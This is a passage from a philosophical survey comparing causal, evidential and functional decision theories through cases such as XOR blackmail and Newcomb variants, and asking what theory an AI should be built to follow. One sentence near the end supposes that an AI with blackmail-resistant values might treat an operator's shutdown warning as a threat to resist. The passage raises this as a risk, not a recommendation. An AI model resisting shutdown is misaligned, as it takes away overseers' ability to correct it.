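Yudkowsky and Soares have a stronger objection to settled beliefs. An agent in Damascus learns that Death is coming for her tomorrow. Death is a perfect predictor and has already written down whether to look for her in Damascus or Aleppo. She values survival at $1,000,000, and fleeing to Aleppo would cost her $1,000. By Joyce's method, she becomes about equally confident that she will stay and that she will flee. CDT then has her evaluate each option as if Death's location were independent of her choice, so each seems to offer about a 50% chance of survival. Someone offers to sell her, for $1, a truly random coin that even Death can't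 predict. Using it would give her a real 50% chance, but by her calculation she already has that chance, so she declines.

She also believes that she is certain to die without the coin. A critic can therefore object that by following CDT she ignores her own beliefs about whether she will survive. That objection is a better reason to doubt the theory than an intuition about whether to press a button.

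### A seller who predicts the buyer

Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021) describes a follower of CDT who loses money although he could walk away. A seller offers him two boxes for $1 each, and he may buy one or neither. Yesterday she predicted his choice and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Both believe her prediction has a 75% chance of being right.

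Whichever box he buys, there is only a 25% chance that it contains the $3. His average result is:

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

EDT therefore recommends buying nothing. CDT uses the probabilities he assigned to the seller's prediction before taking his own choice into account. Let p₁ be the probability that she expected him to buy the first box, p₂ the second box, and p₀ neither. The first box contains money with probability p₂ + p₀, and the second with probability p₁ + p₀. Together these come to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them must be 0.5 or more. By CDT's calculation, buying that box is worth at least:

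0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

So he buys it. Once he has, he treats his purchase as evidence about the prediction and values the box at only 75 cents.

A causal theorist might object that −$0.25 is an evidential expectation, and that the dispute is about which kind of expectation should guide choice. To meet this objection, Oesterheld and Conitzer add an earlier decision. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The buyer can't bind himself to refuse on Tuesday, and CDT has him treat his future choice like any other fact about the world. He knows that he will buy a box and expects to lose 25 cents, so he pays the 20 cents. He is then certain to lose money, which he could have avoided by refusing both offers. Philosophers use the term "Dutch book" for a set of bets or trades that guarantees a loss.

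The seller needs very little accuracy, which matters because defenders of CDT could say that nobody can predict the buyer well enough. Suppose she is right 51% of the time and puts $2.02 in a box instead of $3. CDT still values one of the boxes at $1.01 or more, and the buyer loses about a cent on average (0.49 × $2.02 − $1). Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. If the buyer were a deterministic program and the seller had its code, she would never be wrong. Neal raises the possibility that nobody could set up this case, but leaves the question open.

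A buyer with a coin could choose a box at random and gain 50 cents on average. But if the seller watches him and removes the money when he tosses a coin, tossing it would cause him to lose. CDT therefore tells him not to toss it, and he faces the original offer again.

Another defence is that EDT is also inconsistent over time. In a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, a follower of EDT would pay in advance to bind herself to one-boxing, but would take both boxes once she had seen inside. Oesterheld and Conitzer find this easier to excuse because she has learned something, whereas the buyer learns nothing relevant between Monday and Tuesday and just evaluates a present choice differently from a future one.

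CDT can avoid the loss if its defenders are willing to modify it. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that the buyer might use more than one set of probabilities. The first box is probably empty under one set, and the second is probably empty under another. He would judge each purchase by whichever set makes it look worse, and so would buy nothing. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

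Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, considers similar cases, in which one option is safe and the agent's preferred act changes with her beliefs about what she will do. In these cases, CDT recommends the risky option only if the agent is risk-neutral. Causal theorists can therefore adopt a risk-averse version of CDT, or argue that risk aversion is irrational and that the wish to play safe is a mistake. In the seller's case, though, a buyer risk-averse enough to refuse would also have to turn down a $1 bet that returns $3 if a fair coin lands heads.

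### XOR blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein devised a case in which EDT's followers are the ones who lose money. It is known as XOR blackmail, after the logical term for "exactly one of the two". In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy but honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter demanding $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if exactly one of these statements is true:

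- The house has no termites, and she will pay.
- The house has termites, and she will not pay.

The agent receives the letter, which explains all this. If the predictor is always right, she has no termites and loses only $1,000 if she pays, but has termites and loses $1,000,000 if she refuses. EDT therefore recommends paying. CDT recommends refusing, because paying won't affect the termites. FDT also recommends refusing, because the output of her algorithm affects whether she receives the letter but not whether the house has termites.

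Suppose the chance of termites is 1%. An agent who always pays receives the letter whenever her house is sound, and one who always refuses receives it only when her house is infested. Their average costs are:

- Always pay: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990
- Always refuse: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

Agents who pay and agents who refuse have termites equally often, but those who pay are $990 worse off on average. The critic can therefore point to a predictable loss and also explain it, since paying gives the agent good news about the termites but does nothing to prevent them.

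Defenders of EDT often rely on the "tickle defence", which extends Eells's reply about the smoker's craving to any act whose motives the agent can feel. Eells thought the defence also applied to Newcomb's problem, so that EDT recommends taking both boxes. Anyone who prefers EDT because it recommends one-boxing can't accept that version of the defence.

Even perfect self-knowledge wouldn't help with the letter. Whether the agent receives it depends on what she would actually do, so she would still take paying to be evidence of a sound house. The exception is an agent who is already certain that she will refuse, since the evidential formula then leaves the value of paying undefined. But as Joyce has pointed out, a theory isn't much use as a guide if it gives good advice only to people who are already certain to act well. According to Soares and Fallenstein, attempts to repair EDT by letting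 the agent reconsider halfway through her deliberation have also been largely unsuccessful.

A more effective repair is to choose a policy in advance. The LessWrong post *Smoking Lesion Steelman* describes XOR blackmail as the main effective argument for preferring CDT to EDT, but adds that an updateless version of EDT avoids the problem. Before any letter arrives, an updateless agent compares an expected loss of $10,990 from paying with $10,000 from refusing, and decides to refuse. But she also has to take Left in the version of Bomb where the predictor asks what she would do on seeing the bomb, which is another troubling recommendation.

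The post's next case is meant to be an objection to EDT that this repair can't answer. In a group of robots, half love smoking and value it at 10, while the other half value it at −1. A robot's preferences guide its choices, but it can't observe them. A hunter destroys every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes, and each robot values its own destruction at −100. Smoke-lovers that follow EDT hardly ever smoke, because smoking would be evidence that the hunter will destroy them. Those that follow CDT smoke and are destroyed no more often.

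A reader changed the payoffs to turn the same idea against CDT. In this version, the robots don't mind being destroyed, and smoking is worth 10 to a smoke-lover that the hunter will destroy and −90 to one that he won't. Only smoke-lovers have a reason to smoke, so a smoke-lover following EDT can infer from choosing to smoke that it will be destroyed, and it smokes. A smoke-lover that follows CDT and starts out 50% confident that it is one calculates 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40, and abstains. Another reader thought that abstaining was correct, given what the robot knows. Both theories have trouble with robots that can't detect their own preferences, so the problem may be the robots rather than the theories.

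### The ostrich objection

Lewis complained that EDT recommends managing the news and "commends the ostrich as rational". Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with him about EDT but think that his example, Newcomb's problem, doesn't show this fault. FDT also recommends one-boxing, for a reason that has nothing to do with news, so one-boxing doesn't by itself show that a theory has the fault.

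In a case from Isaacs and Levinstein, kidnappers toss a coin to decide whether they will release John or torture him. Before doing either, they show him a light on two occasions. Each time, the light is red with 90% probability if he will be tortured and 10% probability if he will be released. Otherwise it is green. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure that any later light is red. The kidnappers then erase his memory. John knows that he will make the same choice every time he sees red, and he is now looking at a red light.

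If he doesn't pay, he should think there is a 90% chance that he will be tortured. If he does, he also has to allow for red lights that appear only because he rigged the device. Averaged over many repetitions, a John who pays sees 1.89 red lights when torture is coming and 0.29 when it isn't. His probability of torture on seeing red is therefore:

1.89 / (1.89 + 0.29) ≈ 0.867

Paying appears to reduce the chance of torture from 90% to about 87%, so EDT recommends it. But the coin has already landed, and the kidnappers torture people who pay exactly as often as people who don't. Paying only gets John more bad news, which makes each piece of it less informative. CDT and FDT both recommend keeping the dollar.

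This objection is stronger than simply calling the recommendation wrong, because it identifies the mistake. It relies on the principle that one shouldn't pay to make a warning less informative when nothing else depends on it. Isaacs and Levinstein are more forgiving of a follower of EDT who faces Newcomb's problem and pays $1 not to find out what is in the opaque box. She is trying to keep herself from taking both boxes later, whereas none of John's later choices depend on the light.

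The tickle defence fails here as well, because what matters is what John does, however well he knows his own desires. The doubtful step is the calculation of his beliefs. Some philosophers hold that John should learn from seeing red now only that he sees red at least once. The probability of torture would then be about 84% whether or not he pays, and EDT would recommend not paying. Most specialists reject that view. Isaacs and Levinstein also avoid the objection by making one of the two lights bright and the other dim, in random order, so that John never has the same experience twice. The figure of 0.867 comes from this version. Anyone who thinks memory loss makes John irrational can replace him with a pair of twins, one for each occasion.

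An evidential theorist could again choose a policy before the first light. A policy of paying leaves the chance of torture at 50% and costs money, so an updateless follower of EDT would refuse. But as in the termite case, this means giving up ordinary EDT.

### Comparing the objections

| Case | Recommendation | What the critic objects to | Main doubt about the objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopath button | CDT: press | the verdict that pressing is irrational | her beliefs may change before she acts |
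| Seller with two boxes | CDT: buy one | an average loss of $0.25, or a certain loss of $0.20 | modified versions of CDT buy nothing |
| XOR blackmail | EDT: pay $1,000 | an average loss of $990 | choosing a policy in advance avoids it |
| John's red light | EDT: pay $1 | paying only to make a warning less informative | what John should believe on seeing red |
| Bomb | FDT: take Left | conflict with Guaranteed Payoffs | what the simulation sees |

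Soares and Levinstein regard some of these problems as "uncontroversially fatal" to CDT and EDT and recommend FDT instead, but MacAskill rejects FDT because of Bomb. Each of the three theories faces objections serious enough that a critic who looked at that theory alone could easily reject it.

Suppose someone gives CDT, EDT and FDT a probability of one third each. She considers Bomb, and Left seems wrong to her. As in the earlier examples, she puts the chance of this reaction at 0.3 if FDT is true and 0.6 if it isn't. Her probability for FDT falls to 0.2, and the others rise to 0.4 each. Then she considers the seller and the termites, and has equally strong reactions against CDT and EDT. If the three reactions are independent, her probabilities return to one third each. To prefer one theory, she needs a reason to think the objections to it are weaker than the objections to the others.

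One possible reason is that some objections rest on recommendations that follow more clearly from the theory they target. The seller's profit and the payment to the termite predictor follow from the standard formulas in a few lines. The psychopath button case depends on the agent acting before her beliefs have settled, and the original version of Bomb omits a detail that can reverse FDT's recommendation. A critic should give these two cases less weight, or use the repaired version of Bomb.

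The severity of the recommendations is harder to compare. Burning to death is far worse than losing 25 cents. But an agent who would take Left almost never finds a bomb there, while the seller can repeat her offer whenever she finds a buyer. Whether that rarity matters is part of the dispute over Bomb.

A good explanation of why a theory gives a troubling recommendation strengthens the objection and helps avoid counting it twice. Yudkowsky and Soares think that EDT considers too many correlations between an agent's act and the world, and CDT too few. If they are right about EDT, the termites and John's red light show the same fault, so someone already persuaded by one case learns little from the other.

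Isaacs and Levinstein point out that any sensible theory does best by its own standard, so the strongest objection is one that makes the standard itself look foolish. The seller case comes close to doing this to CDT, because the buyer, following CDT, pays on Monday to avoid the choice that CDT will recommend on Tuesday. A follower of EDT would also pay in advance to bind herself to refuse the termite predictor, but she, unlike the buyer, can say that she got new evidence from the letter. Updateless theories avoid this kind of conflict, but they make recommendations, such as Left in Bomb, that causal theorists consider worse.

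All three theories may also be false. Sjölander notes that decades of debate about Newcomb's problem, Death in Damascus and XOR blackmail have produced no consensus. Suppose the undecided person had started with a probability of 0.25 for each of the three theories and for some theory nobody has yet stated. The same three reactions would lower each known theory to 0.2 and raise the unknown one to 0.4.

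## Judging theories by their results instead

If every decision theory sometimes recommends something that looks absurd, one could ignore how the recommendations look and compare the theories' results. A decision theory is meant to help people get what they want, so perhaps the best theory is the one whose followers get the most of what they want. On LessWrong, the slogan for this idea is "rationality is about winning".

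### The argument from utility

Yudkowsky and Soares rest their case for FDT mainly on results. One of their examples is a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. CDT and EDT recommend taking both, since the agent can see the money, while FDT recommends leaving the $1,000. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, and anyone who finds the second box empty takes the $1,000. The average results are:

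- Leave the $1,000 when both boxes are full: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
- Always take both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that leaving the $1,000 looks strange, but say it works. They argue that even supporters of CDT and EDT should be delighted to hear that a daughter they love follows FDT, because she will get more of what she wants from life. It would be odd if the correct theory of rationality were one that loving parents didn't want their children to follow.

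Yudkowsky and Soares also use results to answer the dominance argument for two-boxing. That argument holds the prediction fixed while varying the act, which followers of FDT refuse to do. Each theory has its own version of dominance, so they prefer to compare how much utility the theories achieve.

The example of the daughter is less neutral than it looks, because it relies on what would be good news, which is EDT's standard and one that Yudkowsky and Soares reject. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill imagines a daughter who might have a gene that causes cancer, and would hope that she follows EDT. Her parents would be glad to hear that she doesn't smoke, since this would suggest that she doesn't have the gene, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't conclude that she should abstain. So a causal theorist can agree that it would be good news if a daughter followed FDT and still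 deny that FDT is correct.

### Testing theories by experiment

A defender of FDT could reply that following the theory causes good results and isn't just a sign of them. Greene (2018) develops this idea in *Success-First Decision Theories* by comparing decision theorists to researchers who test drugs. To find out whether a drug works, researchers compare patients who take it with similar patients who don't. Greene proposes testing decision theories the same way, in thought experiments. The theorist describes everything the agent believes, imagines a situation in which those beliefs are accurate and she has unlimited time to think, and works out the average results of following each theory.

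Greene takes the approach from the economist Thomas Schelling. Two people in separate rooms win a prize if they both name the same side of a coin. Standard game theory gives them no reason to prefer either side, so players who follow it choose at random and win half the time. Most people say "heads" and win much more often. Schelling concluded that the rule that works best is a rational rule, however one justifies it.

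Several philosophers had already tied rationality to success. In 1986, David Gauthier proposed that a disposition to choose in a certain way is rational if no other disposition would lead to choices with higher expected utility. In 1990, Edward McClennen described a "resolute chooser", who adopts the plan that looks best and carries it out even if she would later do better by departing from it. In 2010, Christopher Meacham suggested that agents should do what they would have bound themselves to do, judging by the probabilities they started with. Greene thinks none of these theories fully succeeds. For example, a resolute chooser takes both boxes if she first hears of the predictor when the boxes are already in front of her, because she had no chance to make a plan.

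Before running one of these experiments, somebody has to decide what to vary. Greene shows that the answer to Newcomb's problem depends on this decision:

| What the experimenter varies | Result with an opaque box | Result with transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|
| The act, holding the prediction fixed | two boxes | two boxes |
| The act, letting the prediction vary with it | one box | two boxes |
| The agent's decision theory, before the prediction | one box | one box |

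The top row gives CDT's answers and the middle row gives EDT's. Greene prefers the experiment in the bottom row because it seems odd to treat rationality as a handicap. If people have the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, those who do best should be the most rational. This experiment also supports smoking in the lesion problem, because adopting a different theory does not affect who has the lesion.

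Many people will find that convincing, but it is an intuition about what rationality is. Someone who thinks a rational agent makes the best of the options she actually has will prefer the experiment in the top row, and the experiments can't show which view is right.

Greene's test also gives FDT less support than Yudkowsky and Soares need. An agent's theory can affect a prediction only if she adopts it before the prediction is made. If the prediction came before the agent was born, Greene says, the experiment measures the success of whatever produced the agent, not the agent's own rationality. FDT recommends one-boxing whenever the predictor had an accurate model of the agent, no matter how early the prediction was made. So if the long-dead predictor in Bomb died before the agent was born, Greene's test provides no support for taking Left.

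### What "more utility" means

MacAskill agrees with the spirit of judging theories by the utility they achieve, but complains that Yudkowsky and Soares use the phrase in several senses. They variously compare:

- how much people who follow each theory get out of life
- the average result if an agent faced the same dilemma repeatedly
- expected utility, without saying at what point the agent forms the expectation
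- how much utility a theory tends to achieve in practice
- results within a limited class of "fair" problems
- what the agent would receive in possible worlds other than her own

These measures can conflict. Suppose 1,000 one-boxers and 1,000 two-boxers face the original Newcomb's problem, and the predictor correctly predicts the choices of 99% of each group.

| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
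| Opaque box full | 990 people, $1,000,000 each | 10 people, $1,001,000 each |
| Opaque box empty | 10 people, $0 each | 990 people, $1,000 each |
| Average | $990,000 | $11,000 |

Among people with a full box, those who take both get $1,000 more, and the same is true among people with an empty box. But the average one-boxer gets $979,000 more than the average two-boxer. Both sides can accept every figure in the table and still disagree, because they make different comparisons. Causal theorists compare people in the same situation, and say that most two-boxers get little because they never had a chance at the million. One-boxers compare the averages, and say that two-boxers faced empty boxes because they were going to take both.

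Schwarz makes the same point about blackmail. A person already facing a demand for $1 does far better by following CDT and paying. But over a lifetime, people known to follow FDT may do better because blackmailers leave them alone. Schwarz accepts that it can make sense to count this advantage. Counting it amounts to asking which decision rule an engineer should choose to maximize an agent's lifetime utility.

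But the engineer could also change what the agent wants. In Schwarz's prisoner's dilemma with a clone, each prisoner serves one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves ten. Suppose the engineer builds a CDT agent who cares as much about her clone's sentence as about her own. If she confesses, they serve ten years in total whatever the clone does. If she stays silent, they serve two years in total if the clone is also silent and ten if the clone confesses. Silence is never worse and sometimes better, so CDT recommends it.

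A defender of FDT objected in the comments that this confuses an agent's goals with its strategy for achieving them. The objection is good if the aim is to compare decision theories for an agent with fixed goals, but an engineer who only wants successful agents has no reason to keep the goals fixed.

### Fair problems

No theory does best in every possible situation, since a mind reader might give $1,000,000 to followers of EDT and nothing to anyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore claim only that FDT seems to do at least as well as CDT and EDT in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the dilemma at hand. They consider Newcomb's problem fair because the predictor fills the box for anyone she expects to take one box, whatever their reasons.

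Greene similarly requires that rewards and punishments not depend on which theory the agent follows. If someone poisoned every patient who took a flu drug, the deaths would not show that the drug fails to treat flu.

A restriction like this is clearly necessary. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine "alphabetical decision theory", which recommends whichever act comes first in the alphabet. Its followers would do very well if a predictor rewarded them and punished everyone else, but that is no reason to adopt it.

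It is harder to say exactly which problems are fair. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a game against a copy of Fiona, their imaginary follower of FDT. The organiser punishes any player who makes the same choice as the copy, so Fiona always loses, while followers of other theories may win. The game seems to meet the informal definition of fairness, since the outcome depends on what a player does, not why she does it. Yudkowsky and Soares still think it is unfair to Fiona. They would compare her result with that of a CDT follower playing against a copy of herself. But they don't know how to find the matching game in general, and they acknowledge having no formal definition of fairness or of an optimal decision theory.

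Schwarz doubts that a definition could settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about what an outcome "depends on". A causal theorist can say that the outcome of Newcomb's problem also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control, so the problem isn't fair. If dependence means that the act is evidence of the outcome, EDT will often do better than FDT. FDT does better than its rivals only if "depends" is read in a way that suits FDT. Its success in fair problems is therefore weak evidence for the theory, because one has to accept much of the theory to agree on which problems are fair.

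### Cases in which followers of FDT do worse

In Schwarz's simplest counterexample, someone gives followers of FDT a choice between bad and worse options, and followers of CDT a choice between great ones. An engineer who expected her creation to live in that world would be unwise to build it to follow FDT. MacAskill imagines a world where people burn followers of FDT at the stake. Yudkowsky and Soares can fairly reply that these people are punishing a theory rather than a choice. But the examples show that we can't say which theory would give a daughter the best life without knowing what her world is like.

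Schwarz's other counterexample, called Procreation, is harder to dismiss. Someone is deciding whether to have a child. She knows that it would make her miserable, but she would much rather have a miserable life than never have existed. She also has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose that life without a child is worth 100 to her, life with one is worth 60, and never having existed is worth 0. She thinks there is a 50% chance that her father's choice was like hers and that he followed FDT. As Schwarz reads the theory, it has her compare:

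- FDT recommends having a child: 60
- FDT recommends not having one: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50

FDT therefore recommends having the child, which leaves her with 60. A CDT follower with the same father reasons that she already exists, so she stays childless and gets 100.

One reader called the case impossible, because her father would have had a reason to have a child only if his own father had faced the same choice, and so on for ever. Schwarz answered that she only needs some reason to believe her father's choice was like hers. Another reader thought the comparison unfairly favoured CDT, since FDT's followers faced worse possible payoffs. Yudkowsky and Soares could develop this objection by comparing the father to the copy of Fiona. A fair test would then give CDT's follower a father who also followed CDT, and she would probably never have been born.

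A commenter on Schwarz's post proposed a case with smaller stakes, which Schwarz restated. Alice pays Fred $20 on Monday and on Friday asks him to give back $9. Before paying him, she had worked out what FDT would recommend to someone in Fred's position. If it had recommended keeping the money, she would have paid only $10. A follower of FDT therefore returns the $9, since ending up with $11 is better than ending up with $10, while a follower of CDT keeps the whole $20.

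Alice pays Fred $20 whichever theory he follows, so she isn't punishing anyone for following FDT. If she had predicted Fred's own choice instead, the follower of FDT would have ended up with $11 and the follower of CDT with $10. A defender of FDT may say that only this second version is fair, because an agent's payoff should depend on predictions of his own choice but not on what his theory would recommend to somebody else. But under FDT Fred has to consider both, so the defender would have to exclude from the test something the theory treats as relevant to the choice.

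### Choosing the measure

In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) argue that the same difficulty affects any attempt to choose norms of rationality by their performance. They think every precise definition of "good performance" either counts a very wide range of decisions as rational or needs further assumptions.

One standard of good performance is never choosing a strategy that is certain to turn out worse than another. Nearly everyone accepts this standard, but agents with very different beliefs and ways of deciding can all meet it. Another standard is having worked well in the past, but applying it requires judging whether the next problem resembles the earlier ones. For example, trusting one's gut may be a good way to judge people but a bad way to pick stocks. Past success alone can't justify beliefs about which problems are alike, because we would again have to judge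 whether the cases where such beliefs succeeded resemble the new one. A third standard is recommending what already seems right, but applying it means judging theories by their verdicts again.

Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude that we also need principles that we accept because we find them convincing, such as a preference for simpler hypotheses. For example, someone who has no decision theory yet might stand in front of Newcomb's boxes and resolve to adopt whichever theory will make her richest. If she asks what adopting FDT would cause, she finds that she would lose $1,000, because the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty. If she asks what she should expect given that she adopts it, and the predictor is 99% accurate about her, she finds that she should expect to be $979,000 richer. She can't tell which theory does best until she knows which question to ask, and CDT and EDT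 disagree about that.

*Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, a LessWrong post from 2026, finds a similar gap in the argument for refusing blackmail. Refusers are blackmailed less often, which is a good reason to become one in advance. But suppose someone blackmails an AI as soon as it has been created, before it can change itself or commit to anything. The success of other refusers doesn't yet give it a reason to refuse. The post's writer thinks a defender of FDT needs a further claim about reality. The claim might be that refusing prevents blackmail in other branches of reality, that refusing means the blackmail never happened, or that the AI is an abstract computation whose output determines whether the blackmail occurs. The writer is sympathetic to such claims but wants FDT's supporters to state them openly. Yudkowsky and Soares say that agents can benefit from FDT without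 accepting any particular view of what possible worlds are or what an agent "really" can do. They may be right about the calculation, but someone already facing the blackmailer can still ask why she should act on the result.

### What results can settle

In a reply to MacAskill, Demski answered the charge of vagueness by defining success as having the highest expected utility according to the prior for the decision problem. Anyone can calculate this for a single agent in a fully described problem. But UDT does best by definition under this standard, so the standard can't persuade a critic. MacAskill doesn't find it compelling, and their disagreement about Bomb becomes one about whether to measure success before or after the agent sees the bomb.

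Results are better evidence when both sides accept the measure. A theory like the alphabetical one does badly at ordinary choices on any sensible measure, so we can reject it without first settling Newcomb's problem. The follower of CDT who pays the seller 20 cents to cancel Tuesday's sale is a less extreme example. He is certain to lose money, and we can see that without comparing him with luckier people who faced different boxes.

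Even this loss counts against CDT only if a rational agent's choices at different times should fit together. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, some causal theorists, including Joyce, accept that a rational agent can be inconsistent over time. They may see the 20-cent loss as the result of dealing with a later self whom the buyer can't control. But most people will probably find the principle that a rational agent's choices should fit together more plausible than any verdict about predictors, so the predictable loss is a serious objection.

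So judging theories by their results still relies on intuition to choose the measure. This can still be an improvement, because people can discuss principles like "compare people who had the same options" and "compare people before the predictor examined them" without imagining a bomb or a million dollars, and each principle applies to many cases. But people may choose whichever measure favours the theory they already like. Someone who prefers to compare averages because averages favour one-boxing should check whether she still trusts them in the version of Bomb where the simulation sees the bomb, since averages favour taking Left there.

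## Whether a theory is correct and whether an AI should follow it

An engineer can compare decision theories by their results without deciding which of them is true. She may believe that causal decision theory (CDT) is the true theory of rational choice and still refuse to build a machine that follows it. In many disputes about dangerous implications, people treat whether a theory is true and whether a machine should follow it as the same question.

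### A standard and a way of meeting it

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill uses chess to explain the difference. A player wins by checkmating the opponent's king, but a beginner who thought only about checkmate would play worse than if she followed rules of thumb, such as not bringing her queen out too early. Moral philosophers likewise separate a criterion of rightness, the standard that makes an act right or rational, from a decision procedure, the process an agent runs to make choices. MacAskill doesn't run CDT, EDT or FDT, and notes that no human brain could do their calculations from moment to moment.

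In 2019 the researcher Ben Garfinkel applied this distinction to AI. Garfinkel uses "R_CDT" for the claim that a decision is rational only if it can be expected to cause the largest increase in value, and "P_CDT" for the procedure of always doing what R_CDT counts as rational. Someone who accepts R_CDT need not want machines that run P_CDT, because building a machine is itself a decision, and under R_CDT the rational choice is to build whichever machine can be expected to have the best effects. Garfinkel was sympathetic to CDT but opposed building AI systems that consistently act on it, and knew of no other supporter of CDT who wanted to build them.

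Suppose an engineer who accepts R_CDT is writing a program that will face Newcomb's problem, and an accurate predictor will read the code next week. R_CDT recommends writing a program that takes one box, just as it recommends binding oneself to one-boxing before the prediction. Once the predictor has filled the boxes, R_CDT recommends taking both. These recommendations are consistent because they concern different acts, and only the earlier act can affect what the predictor puts in the boxes.

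Someone who believes R_CDT can therefore accept that machines running P_CDT would do badly. Supporters of UDT can likewise argue that it could be the correct account of rational choice even if a machine running it would be dangerous.

### What a follower of CDT would build

An AI that follows CDT and can rewrite its own code is in the engineer's position. It would replace its decision procedure with what writers on the subject call "Son of CDT", not with UDT.

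Suppose the AI rewrites itself on Monday and will face two Newcomb problems on Friday. One predictor read its code on Sunday, and the other will read it on Tuesday. The new code can influence Tuesday's prediction, so the AI writes a rule to take one box in that problem. It can't change Sunday's prediction, so it writes a rule to take both boxes in the other. If both predictors are good, it will probably get $1,000,000 from one problem and $1,000 from the other. An AI that follows FDT would take one box in both, as long as both predictors had modelled its algorithm.

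Garfinkel doubts that the choice of criterion matters much in practice. Under a rival criterion that Garfinkel calls R_UDT, an act is rational only if it would have been chosen by the procedure that yields the most expected value when an agent follows it throughout its life. R_CDT and R_UDT both seem to favour building an AI that would take one box even when both boxes are transparent.

This agreement is less likely to hold when the engineers' own choices are correlated. Suppose two companies each write a program to play against the other's in a single prisoner's dilemma, and their engineers think almost exactly alike. An engineer who accepts CDT treats the other company's program as fixed and builds one that defects. An engineer who accepts EDT treats her own choice as evidence about her counterpart's and builds one that cooperates. If one company supplied both programs, CDT would also favour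 cooperators, because a single choice would then cause both programs to cooperate. So engineers can sometimes ignore the dispute about criteria, but not when their own choices are as closely correlated as those of their programs.

### Evaluating agents and changing their values

MacAskill proposes to keep CDT and apply it more widely. On "global" CDT, the right act, character, habit or rule is the one that can be expected to cause the best outcome. Defecting may then be the right act in a prisoner's dilemma even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates, for example if other people can recognize cooperators and deal only with them. MacAskill rejects the label "rational irrationality" for such cases, because the act of cooperating is irrational while the disposition to cooperate is rational.

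Global CDT is more useful to an engineer than to someone who is already facing a choice. Under global CDT, the right act for a blackmail victim is to pay, but the right disposition is to refuse. If she can still choose, she can't conform to both. An engineer avoids this conflict because she chooses only the AI's disposition. MacAskill adds that the best thing to code into an AI would be far messier than any of the three theories and would depend more on the AI's environment and computing power.

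Schwarz would keep the decision theory and change what the agent wants. One example is an agent that cares about its clone. Another is a blackmail victim so proud that he would rather be ruined along with the blackmailer than submit. Under CDT, such a person should refuse, and blackmailers who know this will leave him alone.

The side effects could be serious in an AI. If ruin would cost the AI $1,000,000 and a blackmailer wants $1, the AI must dislike giving in more than it would dislike losing $999,999 before CDT recommends refusing. That dislike would also influence its other choices, and it might treat an operator's shutdown warning as a threat to resist. Schwarz concedes that a CDT agent with altered values would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but says that such situations practically never arise in worlds like ours. That claim is more plausible for people than for software,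 because anyone who has an AI's code can predict what it will do.

### Whether brains and machines need different answers

Rob Bensinger objected to the idea that philosophers and AI researchers are asking different questions. Bensinger thinks that what makes a decision good is the same in a brain as in an AI, just as the rules of arithmetic are the same for people and calculators. Moving a computation from carbon to silicon doesn't change whether it is correct. Bensinger also sees no deep difference between a person who builds an AI, an AI that builds another AI, and an agent who improves her own reasoning for the future.

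Garfinkel agreed about brains and machines but replied that the distinction between a criterion and a procedure applies to both. A person can believe the criterion, R_CDT, and still train herself not to follow the procedure, P_CDT.

Bensinger is right that it makes no difference what material a procedure runs on, but it doesn't follow that the procedure most worth having gives correct answers. Suppose an eccentric pays $1,000,000 to anyone who builds a calculator that shows 7337 as the sum of 6288 and 1048, or who memorises that answer. People then have a good reason to do either, but the sum is still 7336.

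Bensinger could reply that arithmetic is about numbers, whereas decision theory is about how to get what one wants. This reply has some force. Chess players use rules of thumb because their minds are limited, but even an agent with unlimited time to calculate would have reason to avoid P_CDT if predictors were going to examine her. It is odd for a standard of rational choice to imply that even perfect reasoners should stop meeting it.

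A causal theorist can answer that any standard for acts would give such advice in a world where someone rewards people for violating it. Whether this answer is good enough depends on whether rationality is supposed to guarantee success, which success-first theorists and their critics dispute. Bensinger's argument relies on the success-first view, so it can't establish that the best theory to build into a machine is also the correct one.

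### How the cost of error affects the decision to build

Even someone who thinks a theory is probably correct may have good reason not to build a machine that follows it. Philosophers of science call a similar problem "inductive risk", the risk of harm from accepting something false or rejecting something true. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists have to consider how bad a mistake would be when they decide whether their evidence is strong enough. We should want much better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

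Heather Douglas, who revived the argument in 2000, later set a limit on it. She argued that we may demand more evidence when a mistake would do more harm, but must not count our dislike of a conclusion as evidence against it.

Suppose a developer gives a decision theory a probability of 0.8. A machine that follows the theory will produce a gain of 10 if the theory is correct and a loss of 100 if it isn't. The expected value of building the machine is:

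0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12

She shouldn't build it, because her confidence in the theory is 0.8 and building is worthwhile only above 100/110, or about 0.91. If the loss were only 30, the threshold would be 0.75, and she should build it with the same confidence in the theory.

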